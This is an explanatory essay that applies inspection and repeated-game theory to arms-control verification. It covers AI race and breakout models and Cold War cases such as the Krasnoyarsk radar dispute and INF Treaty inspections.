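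A treaty that fixes the number of inspections is a less reliable form of commitment. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), a RAND study, considers an inspector who must spread a limited number of inspections over items from an assembly line or over seismic events that might be nuclear tests. In the version von Stengel describes, the other side can count the inspector's visits.

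Suppose A has one inspection for two rounds and B intends at most one violation, again with a gain of 10 or a loss of 30. A's best plan is to inspect in the first round with 20 percent probability, and otherwise in the second. B can still expect to gain 2, either by violating at once or by waiting and violating only if A has already used its inspection. One inspection every two rounds therefore deters B less than an independent 25 percent chance of inspection in each round, even though A inspects twice as often. An annual inspection quota has the same weakness if the inspector uses it up early.

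Von Stengel extended Dresher's game to several violations, such as repeated thefts of nuclear material that together provide enough for a bomb. If the penalty for each violation is proportional to the gain from it, the inspector's best schedule is the same however many violations the other side has planned or already completed. The inspector can therefore follow the schedule without knowing which violations it has missed.

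### Research for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency

Cold War governments paid for much of this theory. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) dates the first phase of research to 1961–1968, when the main subject was a nuclear test ban. The Non-Proliferation Treaty then shifted attention to accounting for nuclear material, and measurement error became central to the models.

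In the Geneva talks on reducing nuclear arsenals, neither side knew how many weapons the other had. The important number was how many each would keep, not how many it destroyed. Robert Aumann recalls in his *Foreword* (2015) to a textbook on repeated games that the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which was responsible for the American side of the talks, asked the Princeton consulting firm Mathematica whether game theory could help. Aumann, who was on the firm's team, and Michael Maschler, later joined by Richard Stearns, studied whether one side could learn the size of the other's arsenal from its tactics in earlier rounds.

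They found that a side cannot use secret information without revealing some of it. The 2015 blog post *Repeated Games, by Jean-François Mertens, Sylvain Sorin, Shmuel Zamir* reproduces a longer extract from the foreword, in which Aumann explains what happens when both sides have secrets and one side's gain is the other's loss. If the game never ends, each side waits for the other to act on its information first, so that it can use what both sides know. If the number of rounds is fixed, waiting too long makes the information worthless, and each side gradually reveals what it knows.

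The team examined arms control, which also offers joint gains, in a 1968 report. Sorin writes in *Reviews and Comments* that they observed that cooperation can be possible and better for both players yet not occur in any equilibrium, because of incomplete information, lack of trust and the possibility of cheating. The folk theorems for private monitoring do not remove this obstacle, because they deal with hidden conduct in a game whose payoffs the players know. Two governments unsure of each other's arsenals may not know what a given agreement is worth to them.

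The same report partly answers the question of who would run von Stengel's roulette wheel. In a "jointly controlled lottery", the players produce a random result through their own moves, without an outsider. For example, A and B could each choose a number from 1 to 4 at the end of every round, and a match would trigger an inspection of that round's conduct. As long as either side chooses at random, the chance of a match is 25 percent, whatever the other does. This requires that neither side see the other's choice before making its own.

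## When one violation could end the contest

Every threat described so far takes effect in later rounds, so none of them can deter a side that expects no later round to matter. A side might expect this because the deal has a known end date or because a single violation could settle the contest for good.

### A known last round

Suppose the running example lasts exactly ten rounds and both sides know it. In the tenth round neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both defect. In the ninth, each knows that the other will defect next time whatever happens, so the threat of defection deters neither and both defect again. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to each earlier round, so both sides defect from the first round on. Each ends up with a total of 10 instead of the 30 that mutual cooperation would have given it.

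People in experiments often cooperate anyway, at least for a while. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a small doubt about the other player can make this rational. For example, B might see a 10 percent chance that A is committed to tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying B's previous move. Even if A has no such commitment, it gains by imitating tit-for-tat, because one unprovoked defection would reveal that it isn't committed and end cooperation for the rest of the game. With the running payoffs, the paper's formula implies that A will certainly keep up the imitation while more than 62 rounds remain, however long the game is. If B sees only a 1 percent chance, the figure is 602. Both figures are upper limits on the number of rounds left when cooperation breaks down, so the actual breakdown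 can come much later.

The doubt can be remote. Even if B knows that A has no commitment to tit-for-tat, cooperation can survive as long as A is unsure whether B knows this. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the theory in the laboratory and found that it predicted behaviour well. Doubt about when the game ends has a similar effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation becomes possible again if the number of rounds is almost, but not quite, common knowledge.

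A fixed end date also does less harm if the two sides have something else to lose. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved a folk theorem for long but finite games, which applies when the one-round game has several equilibria and each player prefers some of them to others. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, but adding a second issue can create more. Suppose that after the last round the two sides can start a joint project worth 3 to each if both join and nothing if neither does, while a side that joins alone loses 1. Both joining and both staying out are stable outcomes, so each side can credibly promise to join only if nobody has cheated. A side that cheats in the last round of the dilemma then gains 2 but loses 3 a round later, and a discount factor δ of 2/3 is enough to deter it.

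An endless game does not guarantee cooperation. In an example from Benoît and Krishna (1998), *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, the discount factor δ starts high and falls gradually towards 1/2. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives 0 and cheating gives 5, so permanent retaliation deters cheating only if δ is at least 0.6. The players can foresee when δ will fall below that threshold and make cooperation impossible, so cooperation unravels from that point back to the start. If cheating gives only 4, the threshold is 1/2, which δ never quite reaches, and cooperation can last.

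### The breakout condition

Breakout removes the threat of retaliation in another way. Suppose A cheats and earns T in each of L rounds before B responds. With probability 1 − q, B then retaliates permanently and A gets P from then on. With probability q, the response comes too late and A keeps earning T forever. Cheating is therefore worth

[(1 − δ^L)T + δ^L(qT + (1 − q)P)] / (1 − δ),

and keeping the deal is worth R/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good if

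δ^L(1 − q) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the running payoffs, the right-hand side is 1/2. Since δ^L is always below 1, no amount of patience is enough once q reaches 1/2.

| Chance of breakout (q) | Lowest δ, lag of 1 round | Lowest δ, lag of 3 rounds | Lowest δ, lag of 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 25% | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 40% | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
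| 50% or more | none | none | none |

A patient side cares more about both losing future cooperation and gaining permanent dominance. As δ approaches 1, only the long-run average payoffs matter, and they are 1 + 4q for cheating and 3 for keeping the deal.

The 50 percent limit on q depends on how much dominance is worth. If the winner earned 11 per round after breakout instead of 5, even a very patient side would cheat once q passed 20 percent. At 21 per round, the limit would be 10 percent.

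A future breakout can also ruin a deal now. If both sides know that q will rise above 1/2 in round ten and stay there, round ten works like a known last round, and cooperation unravels backward from it. Uncertainty about when q will cross 1/2 may soften this effect, as uncertainty about the last round does when the game has an end date.

### Promises from a side that is growing stronger

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Repeated dealings do not deter betrayal, because the victim of the first betrayal will not be alive to retaliate. In the terms used above, q is close to 1.

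A side that sees its rival approaching breakout can also act first. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out when it will. Suppose that a war destroys a fraction d of whatever is in dispute and the winner takes the rest. A's chance of winning is p today and will be p + Δ from the next round on. If B fights now, it can expect (1 − p)(1 − d) per round. If it waits, A will demand what it could then get by fighting, which leaves B with 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d). A very patient B therefore fights now if

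Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war would destroy 20 percent of the value, B attacks when A's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half of it or more, no shift in power is large enough to make attacking worthwhile.

Both sides would do better if A promised to keep its later demands modest, but once A is stronger, it would have no reason to keep that promise. B attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it never expects A to attack. Better verification does not remove the problem, since in the model both sides already know each other's strength and aims.

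A first-strike advantage creates the same difficulty. A side that holds back gives its rival the chance to strike first, and Powell shows that this amounts to a shift of power toward the rival.

The historical evidence suggests that the mechanism more often contributes to war than causes it alone. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power, and Fearon thinks this made them more willing to risk war. But they also seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so he does not attribute the war to preventive motives alone.

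His analysis also suggests that a rising state may gain by giving up or limiting the source of its new strength, because doing so may avert an attack. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make gains of their own in compensation. A gradual shift in power can also avoid war. With d at 20 percent, a sudden rise of 60 percentage points in A's chance of winning would lead to war, but ten rises of 6 points would each be small enough for A to keep B from attacking by making concessions.

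*Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War?* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every field) and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

### Would advanced AI make breakout possible?

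The claim that AI will create such an endgame has three premises: a lead in AI compounds, a large enough lead is decisive, and the rival cannot respond in time. All three must hold for a breakout to succeed. If each has an 80 percent chance of holding given the ones before it, q, the chance that a breakout succeeds, is about 51 percent, just above the limit in the running example. At 70 percent each, q is 34 percent.

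The main reason to expect a lead to compound is that AI can do AI research. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to perform all human cognitive tasks, will design better versions of itself. Suppose two rivals follow the same path of improvement, with one four months behind the other. The same four-month delay matters more when progress is faster. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is twice as capable. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the leader would be 16 times as capable. A violation that takes four months to detect would likewise yield four doublings instead of one.

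However, the leader may not be able to keep its advantage, because a rival could steal its trained model or attack its project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that such attacks, or the threat of them, make a large advantage harder to achieve, though they accept that AI might also strengthen the leader's defences. They add that if racing raises the risk of losing control of AI, rapid self-improvement should raise it too. The self-improvement that extends a lead could then leave no human government or company holding the advantage.

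A large lead seems less likely to be decisive when both sides have nuclear weapons. Tan sets the second mover's payoff at about zero, reasoning that the winner would dominate it militarily and economically. Fearon disputes this in his chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Sarah Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that AGI would provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect missile defence. The attacker could not rehearse the strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver warheads. On this view, even a much richer and better-armed state could not safely invade a nuclear rival.

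Fearon's objection is strong against conquest, but a winner might gain a great deal without invading anyone. Beliefs matter as much as facts because each side decides whether to cheat or strike based on its own estimate of q. As Karl Mueller points out in the same collection, a government that wrongly believes its rival is close to a disarming strike may still launch a preventive attack.

The third premise is that retaliation would come too late. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash's argument that a country can't build its own system in retaliation once its rival has won, but disputes his conclusion. Ash may be right about that, but a country that detects its rival's attempt early could respond in other ways, including sabotage. It can also prepare to withstand a loss. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting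 Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, whoever leads the race. If such measures cut q from 60 to 30 percent, a deal that no amount of patience could sustain before would need a δ of only 0.71, assuming a lag of one round.

### Racing to the precipice

A race can be dangerous even if nobody plans to attack. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures the enmity between teams.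 When e = 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or full safety if that figure exceeds 1. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
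| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity and, in most cases, fewer teams make the race safer. Teams that know nothing about capabilities take the fewest risks. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners. An inspection that confirms a rival's restraint could therefore do harm if it also reveals how close the rival is to winning.

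Sarah Kreps argues nearly the opposite in the RAND collection. She sees a long period of uncertainty about rivals' progress as the main danger because it invites miscalculation. The two arguments concern different mistakes. The teams in the 2013 model never misjudge each other's intentions and cannot agree to slow down, so the model leaves out most of what governments would hope to gain from transparency.

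### When a disaster would hit both sides

If a disaster would be much worse for both sides than losing the race, the prisoner's dilemma can turn into a stag hunt. Using the payoffs from the running example, suppose that cooperation means pausing, defection means racing, and any race has a 10 percent chance of a disaster that gives each side −20. Racing against a side that pauses is then worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5.

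| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | −2, 2.5 |
| **A races** | 2.5, −2 | −1.1, −1.1 |

A now does better by matching B, pausing if B pauses and racing if B races. A should pause only if it thinks B is more than about 64 percent likely to pause. If the disaster had lowered each side's payoff by less than 15, A would still have done better by racing whatever B did.

A risk of shared disaster also makes breakout less attractive. With q at 60 percent, a very patient side averages 3.4 per round by cheating and 3 by keeping the deal. If cheating also had a 12 percent chance of leaving everyone with 0 from then on, its average would fall just below 3.

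*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is already a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries choosing whether to accelerate, where it is certain that exactly one will develop AGI. Cooperation in this model depends on the countries' beliefs. It becomes more stable when the perceived costs of acceleration exceed the advantage of being first, though both may still accelerate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that accumulating risks of misuse or loss of control could create conditions for cooperation.

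Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a disaster would have to be. They set the value of a safe win at 1 and assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of disaster. Suppose the loser gets nothing and a small lead in capability strongly favours the leader. For evenly matched states, their formulas then give three ranges:

- If a disaster costs less than about 1.6, both states race.
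- Between 1.6 and 8.9, both pausing and both racing are stable.
- Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

In an unequal race, however, the leader may pause while the laggard races. If the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both pause, this happens in a range from about 1.4 to 3.6. The leader has little to gain from taking risks, but the laggard has little chance of winning without them. A deal between unequal rivals may therefore need to give the laggard an extra reason to comply.

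The model's term "pause" is misleading, because when both states pause, one still wins the race safely. The model therefore supports careful development more directly than an indefinite halt. Roussel and colleagues also cite expert statements, opinion polls and new government safety institutes since 2023 as signs that the perceived harm of a disaster is rising. None of these shows how leaders would weigh a disaster against defeat by a rival.

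Even if the race is a stag hunt, a promise to pause proves little by itself. In the table above, a side that intends to race gets 2.5 if the other side pauses and −1.1 if the other side also races, so it would promise to pause anyway. Fearon thought it farfetched that two states would fail to coordinate if coordination were their only problem, but here each side also needs evidence of the other's conduct.

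Tan assumes the race has already begun and reaches a much bleaker conclusion. If the rival will race anyway, the danger of disaster is the same whether or not one joins in, so it doesn't affect the decision. The same is true in the table. When B races, A gains 0.9 by racing too, and would still gain 0.9 if the disaster were a thousand times worse. Tan concludes that a greater shared danger does not slow the race and that smaller disasters along the way would not stop it either.

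The cancellation depends on a second racer adding no danger. If a second racer raised the chance of disaster from 10 to 15 percent, A would get −2.15 by racing against a racing rival and −2 by pausing, so it would pause. Two hurried projects could plausibly be more dangerous than one, especially if each cuts corners because of the other.

Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause, or sharing the winner's gains so that coming second is less damaging. In the table, raising the running payoff for being beaten from 0 to more than 1 would remove a side's reason to race when its rival is racing. However, no court could impose liability on two dominant states. By Fearon's argument, a side would also have little reason to believe its rival's promise to share the gains after winning, because winning would make the rival much stronger.

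## Watching from outside with satellites, 1963 to 1989

For most of the Cold War, the Soviet Union refused to admit American inspectors to its military sites, and the two governments never agreed on a neutral verifier. So until the late 1980s, their arms agreements mainly limited what each side could check from outside with its own equipment.

### The test ban of 1963

The two governments, together with Britain, first tried to ban all nuclear tests. Explosions in the air were fairly easy to detect from a distance. Underground tests were harder to detect because seismologists could not always tell them from earthquakes (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). A site visit could settle a doubtful case, but it would also give the visitors a chance to spy.

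The negotiators argued for years over the number of visits. According to a chronology in Time, the United States suggested 20 a year in 1960 and the Soviet Union offered three. In November 1961 Moscow withdrew its offer, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* recounts that Khrushchev dropped his absolute opposition to visits in a letter to Kennedy in December 1962. By February 1963 the United States was asking for seven visits and the Soviet Union was offering two or three.

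They also disagreed about who would run the detection system. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that the Soviets opposed a worldwide system under a single administrator. Khrushchev had told the American columnist Walter Lippmann in 1961 that there were neutral countries but no neutral men.

The quotas of three and seven were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept. Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert. The practical value of a quota depended on the number of doubtful tremors. Suppose seismometers record 50 a year and inspectors choose among them at random. A single hidden test then has a 6 percent chance of a visit under a quota of three and a 14 percent chance under a quota of seven. Both are well below the 25 percent needed for deterrence in the earlier inspection example. If better instruments reduced the doubtful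 tremors to 12, three visits would give a 25 percent chance and deter more than seven visits would with 50 tremors.

A state that needed several tests would be easier to catch. If five of the 50 tremors were hidden tests, inspectors would have a 28 percent chance of visiting at least one of the five in three visits and a 55 percent chance in seven.

The negotiators eventually left underground tests out of the treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, this removed the need for the inspections that worried the Kremlin, and the final talks in Moscow took only 12 days. EBSCO notes that underground testing then increased. The treaty was easy to keep partly because both sides could still legally develop new weapons.

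### Counting large objects

In May 1972 Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements from SALT I, the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against such missiles, which left each side open to the other's retaliation.

Satellites could photograph most of what these agreements limited. Missile silos took months to dig and could not be moved, and submarines came out of known shipyards. Satellites could not show how many spare missiles were in a warehouse or how many warheads were under a nose cone, and the Interim Agreement limited neither. Both sides kept fitting more warheads to each missile, just as they had moved their nuclear tests underground after tests elsewhere were banned.

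The ABM Treaty (1972) allowed each side to defend two areas, with up to 100 interceptor launchers in each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area. The treaty banned mobile systems, which would have been hard to count. It also required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the country and face outward. A radar there can spot approaching missiles but is badly placed to guide interceptors defending the interior.

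The radar rule guarded against breakout. A nationwide defence would need large radars, which take years to build and are useless until finished. If the other side sees one early enough, the violator is caught before it has gained anything, so the detection lag L is effectively zero. The victim also has time to respond, which keeps q, the chance that a breakout succeeds, low.

### Protecting the watchers

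In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit in Paris collapsed. In 1972 both SALT I agreements protected spying by satellite, though one of them, the ABM Treaty, never uses the word "satellite". The agreements refer instead to "national technical means", a term for the satellites, sensors and listening posts a state uses to check another state from outside its territory.

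Each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means and not to impede them by deliberate concealment. The Interim Agreement, which the Aerospace Corporation (2021) reprints, contains the same promises. The ban on interference is easier to enforce, because a government notices at once when its satellite is blinded but doesn't notice successful concealment. Both agreements also let the parties keep their existing construction and assembly practices, so a shipyard that already worked under a roof could go on doing so.

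The ABM Treaty set up the Standing Consultative Commission to handle complaints. Representatives of the two governments met there in private at least twice a year. They could discuss ambiguous activities, exchange information voluntarily and agree on how to dismantle banned weapons. The commission had no judge and could not rule that either side had broken the treaty.

The two sides could still settle disputes when the accused side could easily reassure the other. The Soviet Union once appeared to be digging new missile silos, which the Interim Agreement prohibited. Soviet delegates said these were command centres, and the Soviets eventually laid out pieces of the structures for American satellites to see. In 1973 and 1974, American intelligence noticed a Soviet air-defence radar operating during tests of missile interceptors. The activity stopped soon after the United States raised it, and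 in 1978 the two sides agreed on a definition of testing a radar "in an ABM mode".

In 1982 the US government reported that, in every case it had raised, either the Soviet activity had stopped or further information had eased its concern. Three years later, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger complained that the commission had resolved no significant compliance issue. By then the United States was pressing a much harder case, the radar near Krasnoyarsk.

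Disputes over the treaty's meaning were harder to settle than disputes over facts. In 1985 the Reagan administration claimed that the ban on developing and testing mobile systems covered only the technology of 1972. Under this reading the United States could have tested space-based lasers for its planned missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative. Moscow rejected the reading, as did every American negotiator of the treaty except Paul Nitze. Strong majorities in both houses of Congress also opposed it, but no court could decide between the two readings.

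### Scrambled signals from missile tests

SALT II, signed in 1979, limited the characteristics of missiles as well as their number. It allowed each side only one new type of light land-based missile, and a missile could count as new if a property such as its length or lifting power changed by more than 5 percent.

A satellite photograph cannot show how much a missile can lift, so American analysts relied partly on telemetry, the measurements a missile radios to its engineers during a test flight. Listening posts outside the Soviet Union could pick up these signals, but the Soviets had begun to encrypt some of them.

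SALT II banned encryption only where it impeded verification of the treaty, but it did not list the measurements that verification required. When the Americans complained, the Soviets asked which signals they were missing. The Americans would not say, because the answer would have revealed what their listening posts could intercept. National technical means are a form of private monitoring, and a side that shares the evidence from them to prove its case may lose the source.

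The United States never ratified SALT II, though both governments said they would observe its limits. Reagan abandoned those limits in 1986 and cited encryption as one of the Soviet violations.

### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

In September 1979 the Soviet government approved a plan for a network of large early-warning radars, including one near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk, according to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002). American analysts identified the site from satellite images in July 1983. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a secret report named after a nearby settlement, estimated that construction had been under way for two to two and a half years. One of the two main buildings was to be 86 metres high.

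The radar stood about 760 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed northeast across Siberia. In that direction the border was almost 3,000 miles away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. An early-warning radar there would break both parts of the treaty's rule. But the two sides had also agreed that large radars for tracking objects in space could be built anywhere, and Moscow said this was one of them.

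The Center's analysts inferred the radar's purpose partly from the tilt of its antennas, which they compared with that of known Soviet radars.

| Soviet radar | Tilt of the antenna face |
|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk | 20° |
| Other new early-warning radars | 20° |
| Older early-warning radars | 20° |
| Older satellite-tracking radars | 20°, 40°, 60° and 80°, used together |
| Battle-management radars near Moscow | 25° |
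| Interceptor-guidance radar near Moscow | 30° |

The older satellite-tracking radars used several angles to follow objects across the whole sky. Krasnoyarsk had the single low angle of an early-warning radar, and it filled a gap in Soviet coverage to the northeast. Podvig thinks the Soviet explanation was partly true, since the radar would certainly have tracked satellites as well. But it was the same type as the early-warning radars at Pechora and Gabala, so the treaty's restrictions should have applied.

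American officials agreed that the radar was illegal but disagreed about how dangerous it was. The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986) reported that the Defense Department saw it as a possible first step towards a nationwide missile defence, while CIA officials said it could give early warning of an American attack. An internal 1986 CIA report found that the Soviets had chosen the site to save money and to be near transport (Hoffman, *The Glasnost tours*, 2010). Covering the gap legally would have required one or even two radars in remote northeastern Siberia.

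By 1987 outsiders could observe the site too. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that *Jane's Defence Weekly* had published a satellite photograph from a Swedish company that appeared to confirm the American charge. The photograph made the Soviet explanation harder to defend in public, but the company had no power to make the Soviet Union dismantle the radar.

### A response short of withdrawal

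Either side could leave the ABM Treaty on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests, but the United States stayed in. In July 1988 Colin Powell sent Reagan a staff paper on a less drastic step, attached to a *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*. Reagan could declare the radar a "material breach", meaning a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. The United States would then claim the right to suspend some or all of the treaty.

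Most of the government's experts thought the radar met the definition, because the construction already completed had reduced the warning time the treaty was supposed to provide. But no agency wanted to suspend any part of the treaty. The staff paper noted a concern that declaring a breach and then doing nothing might signal weakness.

According to Powell's follow-up memorandum, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci wanted to declare a breach, while Secretary of State George Shultz and the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed it. Shultz argued that the Soviet Union was better placed to build missile defences in the near term, so the United States would lose more if the treaty collapsed. The government had also failed to find a proportionate response. The case shows the weakness of permanent retaliation, since ending the agreement would have hurt the United States, the victim of the breach. Reagan decided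 not to declare a breach at that summer's treaty review.

The United States also refused to conclude another strategic arms treaty, which Moscow wanted, until the Soviets dismantled the radar. A briefing paper for the incoming Bush administration, quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, shows that Washington wanted them to destroy the foundations as well as the buildings. A violator that kept the foundations could rebuild sooner, so removing them restored some of the lost warning time.

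### How Moscow gave way

Soviet officials knew their explanation was weak. In an internal note of December 1986, Katayev (1986), a Communist Party arms specialist, conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty because it faced inland. In September 1987 the Soviets let members of Congress tour the site. The visitors took more than 1,000 photographs and found ordinary windows and no protection against nuclear blast, which made the site an unlikely centre for fighting a nuclear war. The next month Gorbachev announced a one-year halt to construction. Shultz replied that the Soviets would have to dismantle the radar.

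The National Security Archive's *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* is a translation of a memo that Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze and five other senior officials signed that November. They accused the United States of breaking the treaty with new radars in Greenland and Britain, which Washington called upgrades of existing ones. They proposed that both sides mothball the disputed radars and drop their claims. As a last resort, they proposed dismantling the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both sides agreed not to leave the treaty for ten years.

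Moscow publicly made a similar offer in 1988, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*, and later proposed turning the site into an international space centre. Washington rejected both. An ambassador told the newspaper, in *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*, that the dispute had become a matter of "face", because the Americans insisted on an admission that the Soviets refused to make.

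In September 1989 the Soviets agreed to dismantle the whole radar without conditions. A month later Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an "open violation" of the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman calls this explanation dubious, since Shevardnadze had signed the 1987 memo.

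### Was this a success for self-enforcement?

The treaty failed to deter the Soviet government, which approved the radar only seven years after signing, apparently to save money, and hoped that labeling it a space-tracking radar would protect it. Although the structure was taller than most office blocks, builders worked on it for at least two years before anyone in Washington noticed.

The United States still detected the radar early enough to have years to consider its response without facing a working missile defence, and the Soviets never completed the radar. Leaving the treaty in 1983 would have freed the Soviets to build as many such radars as they liked and removed their reason to take this one down.

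The role of American pressure in the result is harder to judge. The Soviets had planned to trade the radar for concessions and eventually gave it up without getting any, which suggests they cared about the arms treaties Washington was holding back. But the same demand had achieved little before Gorbachev began to open up Soviet military policy. More than six years passed between the discovery of the radar and the promise to dismantle it, and a more secretive leadership might have held out longer.

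Krasnoyarsk was also an easy test, because the violation was slow, visible and of little immediate military use. Podvig judges that the gap in coverage was not a serious problem for Moscow, since the only American missiles that could exploit it were unsuited to a disarming first strike. The case is good evidence that a self-enforcing agreement can survive a violation of that kind, but weak evidence that the two sides could have handled a real breakout.

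### Why laboratories were different

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, about six weeks before the ABM Treaty, and soon expanded its secret germ-weapons programme. Biopreparat, an organization that outwardly made drugs and vaccines, ran much of the work. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the facility but could not prove it, and some Western scientists found the Soviet account plausible. Outsiders learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had led the Communist Party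 in the Sverdlovsk region during the outbreak, acknowledged that military work had caused it and that the programme had continued in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention.

A programme far larger than one radar therefore stayed largely hidden for well over a decade, and only an accident and a defector exposed it. A government deciding whether to sign a treaty cannot rely on either.

Daley explains the difference using Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's comparison of missiles with biotechnology. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and looks like little else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may hold commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. A satellite photograph cannot show which product the factory makes, and an inspector who goes inside to find out may also learn those secrets. Daley adds that disputes between governments over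 biodefence and export controls were also an obstacle to verifying the convention.

A half-built silo or radar also stands in the open for months or years before it can be used. A laboratory with the right strain and equipment can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria within weeks, so even a reliable sighting of a germ-weapons plant might come too late for the kind of slow pressure that worked at Krasnoyarsk.

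## Inspecting each other's sites, 1987 to 2026

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987, while their governments were still arguing about the Krasnoyarsk radar. The treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and let each side inspect the other's missile bases. The United States had proposed on-site inspection for more than 30 years. By July 1987 the Soviet Union had accepted it in principle, along with an exchange of data, according to the official narrative in *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987).

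A complete ban is easier to check than a ceiling. After the treaty's deadline for destroying the banned missiles, finding even one, such as a Soviet SS-20, would prove a violation, and nobody would have to count the rest.

### What the inspectors could see

Each side first declared how many missiles it had and where they were. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993), the official American history, records that in July and August 1988 American teams checked these declarations in 114 inspections and Soviet teams in 31. Together they listed 7,681 missiles, launchers and other items. Each side also measured a sample of every banned type, so that later inspectors would know what to look for. After that, each could make up to 20 short-notice visits a year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

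The treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reprints, set the rules for these visits.

| Inspectors could | Inspectors could not |
|---|---|
| Name the site after landing and expect to reach it within nine hours | Visit a site that was not on the agreed list |
| Bring measuring tools, scales and radiation detectors | Take photographs themselves (their escorts took them on request) |
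| Look inside buildings and vehicles large enough to hold a banned item | Search smaller spaces or take a missile apart |
| Watch the exits and check large vehicles before they left | Stay longer than 24 hours without their escorts' consent |
| Record an unresolved doubt in a report that both sides signed | Rule that the host had broken the treaty |

The size rule addressed the transparency–security trade-off, the problem that access wide enough to reveal cheating may also reveal other secrets. The host could keep a room shut if it was too small for a missile or launcher. The protocol also barred the host from moving missiles off the site after one hour, so that it couldn't use the nine hours to hide them.

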